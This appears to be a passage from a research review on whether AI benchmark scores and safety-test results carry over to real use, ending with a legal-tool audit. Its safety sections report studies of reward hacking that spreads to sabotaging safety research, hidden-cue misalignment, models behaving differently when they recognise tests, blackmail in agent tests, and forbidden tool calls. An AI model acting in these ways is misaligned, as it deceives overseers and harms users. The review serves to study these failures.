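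The launch scores on ARC-AGI-3 were strong evidence against easy transfer. In April 2026 Donahue estimated the leading model's time horizon on METR's software tasks at about 12 hours, yet a month earlier frontier models had failed almost completely at ARC-AGI-3's puzzles, which people could solve. A forecast based on a common factor would not have predicted this failure. Eight months later, frontier models no longer failed this way. These later scores are weaker evidence about transfer than the launch scores, because developers had had time to train for puzzles of this kind.

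The robot result extends the claim to physical control, though only in simulation. The 95% interval for 61 successes in 100 independent episodes is about 51% to 70%. The uncertainty about other robot tasks is much larger because the episodes came from only ten tasks, a problem that also arises with questions written from one template.

### The set-up is part of what was tested

Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores differ by almost 30 points, although the model and the benchmark are the same. On the standard set-up, Fable 5.2 leads Astra by under 9 points. Comparing Astra's 100% with Fable's 79% would put Astra ahead instead, for a reason that may have nothing to do with either model.

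A language model only produces text. Other software, often called a *scaffold* or *harness*, runs the model's commands, returns the results, and controls what the model sees and when it stops. A better harness can improve results as much as a better model. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* credits much of the practical progress of 2025 to harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex. After trials on a small, separate set of tasks, METR chooses a harness for each new model and adjusts it to prevent spurious failures.

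The tested domain therefore includes the set-up as well as the inputs. Which result to use depends on the claim. The adapted run is enough to show that Astra can solve such puzzles. The 70.3% is probably a better guide for a customer who will connect Astra to ordinary software, but only if that software resembles the standard set-up. A comparison between models requires either the same set-up for all of them or equal effort to find the best set-up for each.

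### Work without an automatic score

In 2026, models had their weakest results on work that requires judging what is worth doing. METR found that Mythos 5 solved software tasks that had defeated every public model it had tested before, but that on an open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on. In November, METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, but only "on verifiable tasks". For the same update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

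Success rates differ between tasks even within one company's research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how its coding agents perform on internal work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models, so no single success rate applies to all of "AI research".

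The research group Epoch AI maintains an index that combines many benchmarks into one capability score, much like the common factor. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real office tasks from Epoch's staff. None of the six models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the gap by converting models' scores on Epoch's index into METR horizons and comparing these with horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

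Part of that gap may reflect how people define the tasks. METR's human times come from people new to the project, and METR says they probably overestimate how long an expert with the usual context would need. If an insider is four times as fast, a two-hour task on METR's scale is a half-hour task inside the company. Real requests can also be impossible as stated. If 15% are, a model must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a *β* of 0.6, it does so only on tasks a fifth as long as those it would otherwise complete 80% of the time. Both figures, the fourfold speed and the 15%, are invented but modest, and together they would produce a twentyfold gap with no change in the model. Naam's warning still holds for anyone planning real work, because that work includes unclear requests and missing context.

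Evidence from the past two years suggests that language models' abilities are not confined to the skills their developers trained. Computer use in 2025, freelance projects in late 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in early 2026 each looked like a clear limit, but on the last two, models went from almost complete failure to substantial success in about a year or less. The evidence is much weaker for the stronger claim that a high score on software or maths implies a similar level elsewhere. When models improve at coding, it is now reasonable to expect them to improve at most other computer-based work too, but the coding score isn't enough to predict how good they will be at a particular job. Epoch had to test them on the job itself to find out.

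## Whether good behaviour in safety tests carries over to use

A model that can do an office job may still leak the files it works with. Developers therefore test conduct as well as skill, such as whether a language model refuses harmful requests or admits that it skipped a step. A claim of good behaviour covers everything the model does after release, but the tests cover a much smaller domain that is unusual in several ways.

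Most safety tests are short text conversations, and most safety datasets are in English. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) adds that testers often choose prompts because they are likely to cause failures. Models can also often detect that a conversation is a test.

### From chat to tools

Safety training mostly teaches a model what to write, but an agent also issues *tool calls*, commands that other software carries out, such as transferring money or opening a patient's record. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether refusals carry over from chat to tool use. Five open-weight models received 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each in a chat version and a version with tools available. Fixed rules flagged unsafe calls, such as those made without a required approval.

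| Model | Requests refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools, on requests refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools, on the other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

The last column follows from the overall rates in the paper. A refusal in chat was some evidence that a model would act safely with tools, but for Qwen3-14B the evidence was weak. The comparison is imperfect because the tool versions named specific tools, so their wording differed too. A low rate also doesn't always reflect good judgement. Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe.

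*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports that models sometimes refused a request after attempting the forbidden action in the same conversation. The study tested six frontier models of the time on requests for protected data, most of them worded to get around safeguards. When the operator's instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 ended 266 runs with a refusal, but in 211 of those (79%) it had already attempted a forbidden tool call. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the share was 7%. Instructions to check authorisation first made all six models safer, but in 219 of about 4,500 runs a model still attempted a forbidden call and then refused.

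*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that refusal scores can't establish that an agent's actions are safe. For example, whether opening a patient's record is harmful depends on what the user is authorised to do, which the text given to the model may not show. The paper proposes limiting an agent's permissions with software outside the model. In Cartagena and Teixeira's experiments, such software didn't detectably reduce attempts at forbidden actions, but it did reduce how often personal data appeared in the answers. Limiting permissions this way makes safety depend less on how the model behaves in untested conditions, much like the rule that switches off a self-driving system outside its design domain.

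### From English to other languages

Safety training in English carries over only partly to languages with little training text. Shin and Hwang (2026) report in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* that models fine-tuned for such languages tend to give unsafe answers more often than models for widely used languages. Transferring parts of an English safety-trained model into the models for languages with little training text made their answers less harmful without further training.

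*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) tested ten languages, only four of which were in the safety training data. Existing methods left safety inadequate in Swahili and Javanese, while the paper's own method worked more evenly across languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offers one possible reason for the weak transfer. Harmful prompts in these languages produced internal values only weakly connected to those for harmful English prompts, whether researchers translated the prompts literally or adapted them to the local culture. This evidence is correlational, but it gives developers a reason to test each language separately.

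### Emergent misalignment

Behaviour learned on one kind of task can also spread much further than intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called *emergent misalignment*. The effect largely disappeared when the training requests explained that the flawed code was for a security course.

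In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result and got the same effect from bad advice in eight other fields. When a user needed money quickly, a model fine-tuned on incorrect advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank. The researchers also found an internal feature, which they call a "toxic persona", that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

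*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) replicated the effect in GPT-4o, where deception scores rose by 23.1 percentage points, but found it inconsistent across open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters.

Training can also produce bad behaviour without being designed to. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing the task, for instance by making a program exit before its tests run. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to do this in coding environments went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. After further safety training, the models behaved well on chat-like tests but still misbehaved on agent tasks. The chat-like tests resembled the safety training, and on their own they would have made the models look safer than they were.

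Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently replicated the spread from reward hacking to broader misalignment. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. Misalignment rose only in the runs that learned to hack. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable in that setting prevented the spread.

They then tried to teach the same idea in advance, by training a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents. The model described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged, so the training seemed to have worked. But after learning to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not been trained on the documents. Tests of the model's stated views had not predicted how later training would change it.

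### How far conduct spreads

Fine-tuning can make one kind of bad behaviour more common without affecting another. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), fine-tuning on synthetic tool-use records raised a model's information-leak rate from 4.6% to about 24%, while its rate of scheming in tests stayed at 0%. Someone who ran only the scheming tests would have missed the increase in leaks.

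Researchers can partly predict where misalignment will appear. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured the distance between the original model's activations on a prompt and its activations on the bad training data. In all twelve settings, training on that data changed the model's responses less for prompts that were further away. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also used the model's activations before fine-tuning to predict how misalignment would differ between questions.

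*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking a small set of internal directions during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread so widely. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cautions that measured misalignment rates change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

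Training a model to behave well in some situations can also improve its behaviour in others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, trained models on realistic scenarios that rewarded beneficial traits, and conduct improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some in fields outside the training. At Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained models on documents about the company's principles and on stories about well-behaved AI. This cut harmful conduct in tests of agents to less than a third of its previous rate, although the documents and stories had nothing to do with the test scenarios. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, Claude Opus 4 had used blackmail in up to 96% of runs of one test, while no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in that test.

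Other results are less encouraging. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further failures among frontier agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud, so the blackmail test isn't enough to judge an agent's conduct as a whole. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews attempts to instil good conduct by training models on synthetic documents before the final stages of training. The benefit lasted through later training in some studies, but in others it faded or didn't extend to more realistic chat and agent tests.

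### Good conduct until a cue appears

Wang and colleagues found that about 200 good examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But their test questions didn't resemble the coding tasks on which the model had learned to misbehave. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for misalignment that such questions might not reveal.

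Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the model was instructed to format its answers as a Python string, the rate was 25%. Asking more standard questions would not have revealed this, because none of them contained the formatting instruction.

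In another experiment, recipes were poisonous only if they contained fish or other seafood. With 20% poisonous recipes in the training data, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned.

A model first trained entirely on insecure code was then trained on 10,000 good examples, which reduced its rate of misaligned answers with the coding cue to 0.41%. That was still about ten times the rate without the cue. These experiments are small and artificial, but real training data also mix good and bad examples, and developers may not know which cues distinguish the bad ones.

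### When the cue is the test itself

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, tests form a separate part of the domain, however realistic their content. Almost none of the model's actual use falls in that part, so good behaviour there doesn't rule out any amount of misbehaviour elsewhere.

Models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts as one or the other. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Within each family of closed models, the newest did best. However, the models were asked to make this distinction, and they may not make it unprompted.

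Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, found a starker difference. GPT-5.2 classified 98.9–100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. In the worst case, a model that behaved well only when it thought it was being tested would do so in about 99% of those tests and about 5% of real conversations.

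Evidence that models act on the distinction between tests and use is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing test awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 made it more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which compliance with requests differed by more than 1% between observed and unobserved settings in only five of 25 models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites another in which adding or removing stated test awareness had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models.

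Developers often track how often a model's output mentions that it may be in a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) found similar rates for the Beam model in safety tests and in real use, except on a test of resistance to attempts to bypass its safeguards. The report adds that a model's not mentioning a test is no evidence that it is unaware of one.

### More realistic tests and checks inside the model

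The UK AI Security Institute has tried to make its tests harder for models to recognise as tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) copied the tools and instructions of a real coding agent and gave four models simulated research work at an AI company. On ordinary tasks, the models could barely tell the simulation from real use. The best was right in 62% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

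When the tasks offered a chance to sabotage safety research, the models recognised the simulation more easily. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of runs with reasoning, and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. A realistic environment can't remove this clue, because the task itself is unusual. But the model might also suspect a test if the same task came up in real use, and then its behaviour in the test would still be evidence of how it behaves in use.

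Williams and colleagues build tests from real users' conversations with an earlier model. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified these simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones. Across several releases, when the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

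The simulation was less good at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that the rates had not changed since the previous model. Its largest error was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate, measured by applying the same graders to conversations after release, was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which matter more when a model uses tools. The method also can't anticipate new kinds of use, and a sample of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million.

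Researchers can also look for test awareness inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal values. The probes distinguished tests from real use in every model studied, although more than 93.9% of the answers contained no sign of awareness. But the examples of real use came from one dataset and the tests from another, so a probe might detect some other difference between the datasets. Even if a probe does detect the difference between tests and real use, this shows only that the model represents that difference, not that its behaviour depends on it.

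### Disposition or condition?

One argument for trusting consistent good behaviour is that behaviour generalises widely. If a few internal features influence behaviour on many topics, then good behaviour across varied tests is evidence about those features, and so about behaviour on untested topics. The broad improvements that Jagadeesh and colleagues report fit this view, especially as they persisted under adversarial pressure.

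The case against assuming that good behaviour in safety tests carries over to use is a version of Goodman's riddle. If no test contains a certain cue, a model that behaves well unless that cue appears will pass the same tests as one that always behaves well. Dubiński and colleagues produced models with this kind of hidden trigger using ordinary training methods. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage in any of their four models, but acknowledge that they might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident of escaping detection.

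Passing varied tests is good evidence that a model doesn't misbehave often and in many settings. How well such tests detect misconduct that occurs only under a certain condition depends on whether the testers can guess the condition. In the fine-tuning experiments, the cues resembled the bad training examples or the instructions that accompanied them. A developer can therefore search the training data for suspicious examples and write tests that look like them, which outside testers usually can't do without access to that data. If a model misbehaves only when it believes nobody is testing it, resemblance to the training data won't help, and the model has to mistake the test for real use.

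## From a benchmark score to a decision about use

Even a safety test that a model mistakes for real use measures only the model's behaviour. Organisations usually use a product built around a model, and their staff often check its output before anyone relies on it. The decision to use the product therefore depends on a chain of claims, most of which people leave unstated. For a legal research tool, the chain might be:

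1. The model answers 90% of the questions in a legal benchmark correctly.
2. It is therefore good at legal reasoning.
3. A research tool built on it will therefore write mostly accurate memos.
4. Lawyers will catch the remaining errors.
5. Clients will therefore get sound advice at lower cost, so the firm should use the tool.

Only the benchmark score is measured. Every other claim in the argument for using the network depends on its own assumption, and the argument fails if any of these assumptions is false.

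### What a benchmark measures

Inferring an ability from a score requires *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability people use it to measure. A test can measure too little of an ability, as when maths problems alone are used to measure reasoning in general. It can also measure something extra. For example, a model may fail a question because the answer must follow a rigid format.

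Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences.

| What the benchmark's designers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Chose at least some items at random | 17.1% |
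| Reported uncertainty or used statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Experts disagree about 47.8% of the definitions, and only about 41% of the benchmarks have a widely accepted one. Many designers also used whatever questions were easy to obtain. For example, some reused problems from the AIME maths competition, which forbids calculators and therefore uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on those problems may not predict how it handles larger numbers.

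The reviewers agreed only moderately. When two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The frequencies also describe what designers reported, so a benchmark without a statistical test may still be good. Although GSM8K's designers reported no error analysis, Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid for school maths. They wanted a clearer argument for extending its results to logical reasoning, because its questions also test reading comprehension and arithmetic.

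### Matching the evidence to the claim

A poor test of reasoning can still be a good test of something narrower. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) therefore start with the claim someone wants to make and ask whether it concerns a *criterion*, which people can measure directly, such as accuracy on textbook problems, or a *construct*, an abstract ability such as reasoning. Their main example is the science benchmark GPQA.

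| Claim based on a high GPQA score | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model can answer other multiple-choice questions of this kind | The questions cover the relevant topics, and results hold in other settings |
| The model would do well in doctoral exams | The same, and models with higher GPQA scores do better in those exams |
| The model is good at scientific reasoning | The same, and GPQA scores correlate with other tests of reasoning and don't just reflect memorised facts |
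| The model can diagnose patients | A test on diagnosis, or evidence that diagnosis depends on the abilities GPQA measures |

If tests showed that GPQA scores reliably predicted exam results, a university could use the scores for that purpose without defining "reasoning" or settling whether GPQA measures it.

Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend stating the intended inference, listing the conditions it needs, gathering evidence for and against those conditions, and limiting the inference to what the evidence supports. They apply this to ImageNet. Models mostly keep their ranking on new images, but their error rates change. ImageNet scores are therefore good evidence of progress in image classification, but not of a model's error rate on images in general. One reason for caution is that 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are dog breeds.

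A ranking may still be a poor guide to use if the score doesn't reflect the harm that errors cause. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this missing condition *consequential validity*. GraphCast, a neural network for weather forecasting, beat an established forecasting system on several measures in WeatherBench, a forecasting benchmark. But standard measures can favour blurry long-range forecasts that hedge between outcomes, and they often penalise errors about rare storms too lightly. An energy company that needs storm warnings could therefore be worse off with the higher-ranked model.

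### Giving an ability a meaning

Claims about an ability also need an account of what the ability is. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should define it by its place in a *nomological network*, a set of testable relations between abilities, tasks and scores. One theory of human intelligence, for example, expects people who reason well to have good working memory. Applied to language models, the method has four steps:

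1. Decide which tasks make up reasoning, which abilities should correlate with it and which should not.
2. Build a benchmark for each task, such as continuing a number sequence, and check that it agrees with independent benchmarks of the same task.
3. Combine the task scores into a reasoning score, then test the expected correlations across many models. Reasoning might correlate with working memory, for instance, but not with emotional intelligence.
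4. If the correlations differ from those expected, revise the benchmarks or the network.

No rule determines whether to revise the benchmarks or the theoretical network that defines "reasoning". Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their design is still immature. Changing the theoretical network also changes what "reasoning" means. A theory of human abilities may fit language models badly too, but Freiesleben prefers to start with one because readers will interpret "reasoning" as they do for people.

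Test scores can correlate with each other as expected without predicting behaviour. Reynolds cites a study in which Jung and colleagues (2026) gave language models human questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. Scores for sexism and racism correlated at 0.47, in line with theory. But the models' rankings on the questionnaires did not match their rankings on related practical tasks, and for sexism and racism, models that ranked higher on the questionnaires tended to rank lower on the tasks.

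The correlations can also change as models do. In Krakauer's (2026) preliminary analysis of four benchmarks, the main common factor explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and 2024, but 64% once reasoning models arrived.

### Sound studies that don't connect

A chain of claims can fail even when good evidence supports each one separately. Reynolds proposes an audit that describes the start and end of every inference using five fields: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Two inferences connect only if the end of one matches the start of the next in all five, or if separate evidence covers any difference.

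Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in a research tool's drafts. These results don't establish that the reviewed memos will nearly always be right, because the benchmark didn't test searching and the review study counted only invented citations. If the tool fails to find a controlling case, one that a court would have to follow, on 20% of requests, and the lawyers don't search for missing cases, one final memo in five will have a serious defect.

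Matching all five fields is still not enough, because an average from one study may not apply equally to every case in the next. The figures below are invented and describe two tools that each draft 100 memos for the same requests.

| Tool | Defective drafts | Caught by lawyers | Defective final memos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower benchmark score | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| Higher benchmark score | 10 | 7 | 3 |

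Lawyers catch 45 of the 50 defective drafts, or 90%. Applying that average to each tool predicts four defective final memos for the lower-scoring tool and one for the higher-scoring tool. The actual numbers are two and three, so the tool with better drafts produces worse final memos. This could happen if its errors were mostly missing cases, which are harder to notice than invented citations. The correct calculation for each tool is

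final defect rate = draft defect rate × share of *that tool's* defects that lawyers miss.

Reynolds therefore adds two checks for studies whose fields match. The studies must make compatible assumptions, including assumptions about differences like this one, and the combined estimate must include the uncertainty from both studies.

### Auditing a legal research tool

Reynolds works through the audit for a hypothetical employment-law group in Ontario that wants a tool to draft one-page memos for lawyers to review line by line.

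| Field | Benchmark | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A language model | The model with a legal database, search settings, instructions, a citation checker and lawyers' review |
| Population | New questions written by the benchmark's rules | Ontario requests about whether a termination clause is enforceable or how much notice of dismissal is reasonable |
| Conditions | Legal texts supplied with each question | The tool searches the firm's database |
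| Outcome | The answer matches a reference answer | The final memo has no serious defect |
| Period | Date of the evaluation | The next six months |

Every field differs. The firm could look for evidence on each difference, but it can cover most of them at once by testing the whole process on its own requests. In the proposed design, the firm uses 200 past requests of each type, with at most one per client file. Before the tool runs, two lawyers list the authorities that each memo must cite, so that the tool's search results can't influence the list.

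The tool drafts each memo twice, once normally and once with similar but irrelevant cases added near the top of its search results. Different lawyers review the two drafts, and scorers assess each draft before and after review. A memo is defective if it contains a citation that can't be traced, cites a source that doesn't support the accompanying statement, or omits a required authority.

The firm decides in advance to approve a use only if the 95% upper bound on its final defect rate is below 3% and no untraceable citation survives review. It rejects a use if the 95% lower bound is above 3% or if such a citation survives. These are the paper's invented results:

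| Request and search condition | Defective drafts | Defective after review | 95% bound on final defect rate | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, normal | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | At most 2.35% | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | At most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice, normal | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | At least 5.90% | Rejected |
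| Reasonable notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | At least 8.41% | Rejected |

If the firm had pooled both types of request under normal conditions, it would have found 19 defects in 400 memos, or 4.75%, and rejected a use that met its standard. For termination clauses with irrelevant cases added, about ten more memos without a defect would bring the upper bound below 3%. But a firm that keeps adding memos until it gets the result it wants can no longer rely on the 95% figure. The bounds also depend on the memos being independent, which is doubtful if the same few lawyers review many of them.

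This study doesn't show that the benchmark predicts defects in the firm's memos. Testing that would require running several tools with different benchmark scores on the same requests. The firm doesn't need to know whether it does, because it can base this decision on its own results instead. Those results don't cover later versions of the model or database. The firm must also weigh lawyers' time and confidentiality, and its 3% limit is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, which test results can't determine.

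### When an average isn't enough

A later step in the chain may need details that a published average omits. Reynolds constructs three cases in which 100 test items have scores under two conditions, such as with and without irrelevant text:

- No item's score changes.
- Half the scores rise by 0.20 and half fall by 0.20.
- No item's score changes, but ten items have an expected loss of 0.80 under both conditions, where loss measures the harm from errors in use.

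If *δ*ᵢ is the change in item *i*'s score and *N* is the number of items, the average change, (1/*N*) × Σ*δ*ᵢ, is zero in all three cases. The average size of the changes, (1/*N*) × Σ|*δ*ᵢ|, is 0.20 when half the scores rise and half fall, but zero in the other two cases. Neither average shows which ten items had large losses, and those items matter most to a firm worried about defective memos.

Reynolds also simulated a case like this with known true answers. The estimated deterioration was 0.0013 among the tenth of items that deteriorated most, while the estimated loss was 0.79 among the riskiest tenth. The simulation shows that the two quantities can differ this much, but not how often they do. Developers can avoid the problem by keeping the results for each item and giving customers or independent auditors enough access to check the cases they care about.

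### Tools advertised as free of hallucination

Companies have made this kind of unsupported inference about legal products. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. Their tools searched a legal database and gave the retrieved documents to a language model along with the user's question.

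Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, ran a preregistered test of three of these tools on more than 200 legal queries. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or cited a source for a statement that the source didn't support. Each tool hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the queries. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool 42%. Another Thomson Reuters tool, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

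Searching a database did help, since all three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4. But the companies had inferred what the answers would be like from how the tools worked, without publishing evidence for that inference. A link can lead to a real case that doesn't support the answer, so a claim about links doesn't establish that the answers are right. The researchers designed the queries to find weaknesses, so the measured rates don't estimate how often lawyers would encounter hallucinations in ordinary work.

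The rates are also out of date, so in the audit's terms the period no longer matches. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) criticises people who still use them against vendors, because current tools are far more accurate. But errors still reach courts. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw tool, but this single case doesn't provide an error rate.

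### Whether existing theory already covers this

Educational researchers already have a theory that requires support for every inference from a test score to its use. Michael Kane, who developed much of it, wrote that strong evidence for one part of an argument doesn't make up for weakness in another. A critic could therefore say that the audit adds nothing to this theory.

Reynolds accepts that Kane's theory has room for the assumptions that connect two studies, but replies that calling an argument a chain already assumes that its links connect. The critic is right about the theory, since the audit adds no new principle of inference, but the audit is useful in practice. When one company tests a model, another builds a tool and a law firm studies its lawyers' reviews, often nobody has checked the whole argument. Recording the same five fields for each study makes mismatches easier to find.

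Nobody has tested whether the audit leads to better decisions. People can complete every field and still rely on poor evidence. In the example of the two tools, the studies appear to match unless the type of defect is recorded, rather than just "defective draft". Choosing the right level of detail requires someone who knows how legal research goes wrong.

### When evidence for a link is missing

The amount of evidence needed depends on the possible harm. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand how much risk is acceptable. For uses such as medical triage, they recommend independent replication and stronger evidence than for puzzle games. They also want developers, outside experts and the people responsible for the risk to review the evidence together and publish the reasons for their decision.

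Collecting data in the claimed domain gives the most direct evidence, but it can be expensive. The Ontario design requires 400 lists of authorities and 800 reviews by lawyers. By the earlier rule of 3/*n*, a limit much stricter than 3% would require many more memos. Even a large study can't include future requests or future models.

Narrowing the claim takes less work, but it gives up some of the tool's benefits. The Ontario group could use the tool only for termination clauses, under conditions like those of the successful test. Someone would then have to keep other requests out, and any they missed would put the tool back into untested conditions. Narrowing after seeing the results is also risky. If a firm looks at 20 separate types of request whose true defect rates are all exactly 3%, the chance that at least one passes a 95% test can be as high as 64%. The firm should therefore test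 the chosen type again on new requests.

A system can also *abstain*, which means passing an input to a person instead of answering. Suppose 80% of inputs are familiar, with a 1% error rate, and 20% are unfamiliar, with a 30% error rate. The overall error rate is 6.8%. If the system declines 90% of the unfamiliar inputs and 10% of the familiar ones, the error rate among its answers falls to 1.8%, and people must handle the 26% of inputs it declined. If it declined a random 26% instead, the error rate would stay at 6.8%.

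Abstention therefore depends on how well the system can recognise inputs it is likely to get wrong. The detectors for unfamiliar materials, described earlier, did little better than chance. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports similar difficulty with language-model agents. Researchers tested 14 models, released up to late 2025, in more than 500 benchmark runs. Most agents couldn't distinguish tasks they would complete correctly from tasks they would fail. Some also failed on different tasks from one run to the next, so a fixed list of tasks to decline wouldn't solve the problem.

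If people check each output, they don't have to predict how often the network will be right. Lean, a proof checker, tests whether every step of a mathematical proof follows from the rules of logic and the stated assumptions. If Lean accepts the proof, it doesn't matter whether the network that wrote it is reliable on other problems. Somebody must still translate the question into Lean's language and check that the translation keeps the intended meaning. Lean can't produce a proof when the network fails to find one, and most kinds of work have no equivalent checker. For example, software can confirm that a legal citation exists, but not that a memo cites every case it should.

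An imperfect checker gives the least protection where the network is weakest. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the network is right 80% of the time, 1.2% of the accepted answers are wrong. On harder questions that the network gets right only 1% of the time, 83% of the accepted answers are wrong. A checker's average error rate is therefore not enough to predict how many of the accepted answers will be wrong on a new kind of question.

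The remaining option is to release a system gradually and monitor it. The Ontario group could begin with a *shadow phase*, running the tool alongside ordinary work without using its memos, and then let lawyers use it as an assistant. Researchers at Princeton University note that 90% accuracy may be enough for an agent that people supervise, but not for one that works alone.

Small releases limit harm, but they can miss rare failures. If a first release produces 10,000 uses a day, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses has about a 95% chance of happening at least once within three days. If users notice and report only one failure in ten, it takes about a month to have the same chance of receiving a report. Some failures, such as omitting a legal authority, may go unnoticed until an opponent finds them. Early users may also differ from later ones, and even a small release can harm people.

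Methods for monitoring AI systems after release are still developing. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops and reviewed research on the subject. The resulting report, NIST (2026), lists gaps, barriers and open questions, and records repeated calls for more guidance.

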